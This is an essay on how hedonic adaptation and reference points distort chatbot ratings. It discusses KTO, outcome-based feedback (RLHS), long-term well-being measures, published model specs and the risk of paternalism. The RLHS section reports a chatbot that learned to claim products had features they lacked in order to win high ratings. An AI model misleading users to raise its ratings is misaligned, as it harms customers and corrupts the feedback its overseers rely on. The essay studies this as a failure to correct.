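Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which it can't derive from observation. This is only partly true for ratings, because an experiment can measure how fast people adapt. If developers leave an assistant unchanged for a random group of users who have just received it, and its ratings fall from 10 to 5, the adaptation rate is 0.5, as long as the users don't start asking harder questions and the developers know how much of the rating, if any, is lasting. But no experiment can show whether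 a benefit that people have stopped noticing still counts towards their welfare.

The other option is to measure expectations or outcomes separately. If a user expects an answer worth 55 and then rates it 5 points better than expected, its quality was 60, whatever the adaptation rate. This works only if people can report their expectations on the same scale, and asking may change what they expect. For some tasks, developers can check the outcome directly, such as whether the code ran or the booking went through.

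In their study of life events, Kimball and colleagues also allowed for expectations by adding a term for people's mood in the six months before an event, because people who see it coming react early. For an assistant, the corresponding period would be the weeks between an update's announcement and its release.

### Comparing two answers

In a side-by-side comparison, a shared reference point doesn't change which answer a person prefers, so developers don't need to know the adaptation rate. But the reference point can change how strong the preference is, because people weigh losses more than gains.

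Suppose answer A has a quality of 60 and answer B has a quality of 50. With Tversky and Kahneman's loss weight of 2.25, and ignoring the curvature of the value function, three users would value them as follows. The last column assumes that 10 units of value equal one point in the Bradley–Terry formula:

| User's reference point | Value of A | Value of B | Difference | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
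| 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 73% |
| 55 | 5 | −11.25 | 16.25 | 84% |
| 70 | −22.5 | −45 | 22.5 | 90% |

All three tend to choose the better answer, but a reward model would score A 1 point above B if it learned from the easygoing user and 2.25 points above B if it learned from the demanding one. If training uses a standard penalty for departing from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, with a weight of 1, a 1-point lead multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B by 2.7, and a 2.25-point lead multiplies them by 9.5. Training would therefore change the chatbot's behaviour most on the questions that demanding users ask, even though A is better by the same amount for everyone.

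The order can also be wrong if people have a separate reference point for each quality of an answer, as in the example of a long-standing GPT-4o user judging GPT-5.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, prove that comparisons can't reveal the values behind them if the reference point stays fixed. Suppose the reference point is zero and two answers have scores of 2 and 1, so both are gains. Subtracting 3 from each score turns them into losses of 1 and 2, but the predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer is still 73%. So a user who is pleased with both answers and one who is dismayed by both can make the same choice.

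### Putting the reference point into the objective

Ethayarajh and colleagues responded by building a reference point into the training objective. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization or KTO, learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it can use thumbs directly. For each answer it calculates:

R = log(P_now / P_before)

P_now is the probability that the chatbot would give this answer now, and P_before is the probability before this stage of training. The reference point z is the average of R over the answers the chatbot would currently give. Training then tries to raise:

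σ(b × (R − z)) for a good answer

σ(b × (z − R)) for a bad answer

Here σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry formula, and b sets its steepness. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this curve instead of prospect theory's exponent, which makes training numerically unstable. If the probability of a good answer has risen from 2% to 4%, its R is 0.69. This counts as progress only if the chatbot has moved less than that from its old behaviour in general.

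KTO matched or beat its main alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. DPO trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In one experiment, KTO scored 53.5% on a test of mathematical reasoning, compared with 40.0% for DPO. Without the reference point, KTO's score fell to 49.5%.

A reference point helps with training, but this one comes from the chatbot's own probabilities rather than from any person, so a demanding user and an easygoing one who rate the same answer share it. The default version also leaves out loss aversion, because it weights good and bad answers equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training generally worked best when the total weight of good answers was between one and one and a half times that of bad ones, whereas Tversky and Kahneman found that people weigh losses more heavily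 than gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues reasonably chose these settings for their performance on tests, so the settings don't measure how users feel.

The simplest way to use star ratings, they suggest, is to treat scores above some threshold as good and scores below it as bad. With a threshold of four stars, the same answer could count as bad when a demanding user gives it three stars and good when an easygoing user gives it five.

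Replacing z with each user's measured expectations would make KTO a better model of raters, but it wouldn't recover their welfare. KTO uses prospect theory to describe how people value answers, then trains the chatbot to produce what they value. If disappointment is a bias, a more accurate model would fit the chatbot more closely to that bias. A correction would have to use the theory in reverse to infer an answer's quality from a thumbs-down, which brings back the original problem of an unknown reference point.

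KTO also departs less from earlier methods than its name suggests. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and a common reinforcement learning method already fit their general definition of an objective with a reference point. A follow-up, *Humanline* (2025), extends the claim to all commonly used methods, which differ in the shape of the value curve and how they construct the reference point.

### Asking after the outcome

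Someone who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by showing raters an outcome before they rated the advice.

They built three simulated settings, in which a chatbot advised on shopping, restaurants or online courses. In the shop, a customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the details of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the result like this:

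- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,800 when $1,500 would have been enough scores 0.83.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, simulated the customers. Under standard training, it compared two conversations right after they ended. Under the new method, it compared them after seeing what the customer had bought and whether the product met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each setting and trained smaller models on them.

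With one of these models, Llama-2-7B, standard training produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true score of −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on ratings given after the outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the true score to 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, the true score was 0.12, so most of the benefit remained. Liang and colleagues explain that a poor simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by causing them.

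They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in the shopping setting. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
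| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and slightly preferred the one that misled people. This is strong evidence that a rating can improve once people know what happened. The evidence for the training method is a little weaker, because real people tested only the finished chatbots. They chose from a few prepared questions and shopped for products they would never own.

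The study doesn't test adaptation, because the second rating came straight after the news about the product. A rating given months later would reflect more of the consequences, but people would also have had time to get used to them. Suppose, as before, that users adapt slowly to a friendlier tone (a = 0.1) and quickly to faster answers (a = 0.5), and that each change improves quality by 10. Either change raises an immediate rating by 10 points. In the fifth period, the friendlier tone adds 6.6 points and the faster answers add 0.6. Waiting therefore corrects for what people couldn't know at the time, but makes it harder to compare benefits that people get used to at different speeds.

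Liang and colleagues prove that a longer view of the outcome brings ratings closer to the true total of a person's rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible error in comparing two outcomes falls from 9 with no extra steps to about 1.1 with 20. But the proof assumes that raters add up their rewards correctly, so it doesn't cover people who have got used to a benefit or who judge an episode by its peak and its end.

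A chatbot could still raise its ratings by promising less, because the person giving the second rating remembers what the chatbot led them to expect. Training on late ratings does not reward the chatbot for exaggerating, but it may reward pessimism in its predictions.

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that developers ask real users, days or weeks after a conversation, about things like regret and progress towards their goals. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship.

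Follow-ups are scarce, so Anderson and colleagues also suggest training signals that are easier to obtain. A model could learn to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. It would be easier still to score each answer for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty, but developers would first have to check that this behaviour leads to better outcomes. Reward shaping could spread the reward for a late result over earlier steps, but as Anderson and colleagues point out, it can't determine which result to aim for.

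### Different questions, fixed examples and longer trials

Developers can also ask whether an answer was useful rather than whether the person liked it. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial gives some reason to expect usefulness ratings to fade less, though its chatbots were equally useful to begin with. The answer to a specific question, such as whether the user has sent the application they were working on, depends less on the user's changing standards than a rating of how helpful the assistant was.

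For larger studies, Anderson and colleagues recommend established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These cover more of a person's life than a thumbs-up does, but adaptation remains a problem because answers about life satisfaction also drift back toward their earlier level after many events. A measure that averages over a whole life may also change too little to show the effect of one assistant.

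A fixed example can separate adaptation from a decline in quality. Suppose developers keep the old assistant, with its quality of 50, and occasionally show its answers to the user who now has the new one. If the new assistant really stays at 60, the user's standard rises and the old answers get worse ratings. If the new assistant is getting worse and the user never adapts, ratings of the old answers stay the same:

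| Period | New assistant | Old assistant, if the user adapts | Old assistant, if the new one is getting worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0 |

If the user adapts, the difference between the two ratings stays at 10, the true improvement, so nobody needs to know the adaptation rate. But this only works if the user doesn't know which answers are old and sees them too rarely for them to lower the reference point. Loss aversion also distorts the result. With a loss weight of 2.25, the old assistant's last two ratings become −11.25 and about −16.9, so the improvement seems to grow from 10 to more than 19. The test would still show that the new assistant hasn't got worse, but not how much better it is than the old one.

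Longer trials measure how much of an early advantage lasts. Some of the advantage fades with use, and a rate of about 5% per session fits Kirk and colleagues' trial. At that rate, a week of daily use removes only about a quarter of the part that fades, and removing nine tenths takes about 45 sessions, or nine weeks of weekday use. Trials also have to follow up the people who lose interest and leave.

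Even a long trial can miss harm that people don't notice or don't connect with the assistant. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) lists weaker skills, weaker social ties and a loss of personal agency among the possible harms of optimising for immediate satisfaction. A student who lets an assistant write every essay might stay just as pleased with it for years. To find out whether the student's writing has suffered, someone would have to test it without the assistant.

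Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement is noisy and can threaten privacy. They want it to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. They also argue that the usual alternatives, such as measures of engagement, can affect people's lives just as much without anyone checking the results.

### Judging an assistant by its role

All these remedies still estimate how satisfied a person is, or would be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes judging an assistant by the standards of its role instead. A good editor points out a flaw in an argument, even if the writer has got used to praise and hears any criticism as a loss. A reward model trained on the writer's ratings may penalize the criticism, but one trained on the quality of the editing should not.

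The proposal is close to current practice. In standard training, paid annotators often judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless, not whether they personally enjoyed it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that such judgments are already about standards, and that describing them as anyone's preferences is a mistake. The paper accepts a single reward score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality.

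The problem is harder for an assistant that helps someone for years. The assistant could aim for what the person would want if they knew more, which accounts for changes that come from learning. But people also come to want different things because they have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment, and these new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore describes how a good assistant should behave when preferences don't determine what it should do. The assistant should admit uncertainty about what the person values, and help them make an informed choice between options that are hard to compare without pretending to know which is best. It should also leave room for their values to change, without manipulating them.

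People have to apply even these standards, and their own expectations can shift. An annotator who has read a thousand excellent answers may mark down the next good one. Written criteria and fixed examples can limit this, but annotators still judge against a reference point when they are asked whether the editing is good instead of how much it pleased them.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is one published standard of this kind. It sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattery and encouraging engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to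 learn how to write it, but relying on Claude may not serve someone who has said they want to improve their skills.

This comes close to Kimball and Willis's standard of well-informed, thoughtful choice, and it doesn't depend on how pleased anyone is. But Askell and colleagues also want people to leave conversations feeling better off, and that feeling can fade like any other. Their comparison with a trusted friend helps to reconcile the two aims. We go back to such friends because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion. A chatbot company can't easily tell from its logs which reason brought a user back.

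The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims for models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers, and that don't cause serious harm. It tells models to follow a chain of command when goals conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. This limits how far a model should act on its own idea of what is good for people, but it leaves more responsibility with those who write the rules.

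Models don't always follow their published aims. OpenAI tested several of its models against the whole Model Spec and found that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These tests cover everything from safety to tone, so they don't show how well a model serves anyone's long-term interests. Checking that would again require following users over time.

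### The risk of paternalism

If an assistant doesn't aim to please people, someone has to decide what is good for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing. It also asks who has the standing to define flourishing, which could be individuals, communities, companies, democratic institutions or some combination. A company that trains one assistant for millions of people could impose a single, possibly mistaken view of the good life on all of them.

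Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection by proposing that developers offer at least one mode optimised for long-term well-being, which users can choose or ignore. Users could ask for a concierge that simply does the task, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and let the user overrule it. Askell and colleagues have a similar rule for everyday requests. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should still try to fix it that way.

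*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes basing legitimacy on agreement, by having AI systems follow principles that the people affected could accept. When a full process of agreement would take too long, the system would use quicker approximations. This is meant to stop one party from imposing its view on the others. But a hypothetical agreement still depends on what the designers think people would accept.

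The objection is strongest when an assistant takes part of a decision away from someone, by refusing to help or by hiding an option because it might make them unhappy later. An assistant that tells someone their business plan has a serious flaw, and then helps with it anyway, is less open to the objection because it leaves the decision to them. Candour alone could prevent most of the harm from flattery, and it requires much less agreement about the good life than withholding help or options does.

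Letting users choose works well for people who want to be challenged, but less well for those whose preferences have adapted. Someone who has used a flattering assistant for a year may be the least likely to switch on a coaching mode, and may switch it off after the first unwelcome comment. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want independent checks on these too. If a company chose its defaults by how many users kept each mode switched on, it would again be targeting immediate satisfaction.

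Competition may push companies in that direction. A different position paper, *Position* (2026), considers the objection that consumers will pick whatever pleases them in the moment, as they have with media designed for engagement. It argues that the present market may not last, because the harms of flattering AI could change what people and regulators demand. That change depends on people noticing the harms, which is harder if they have already got used to them.
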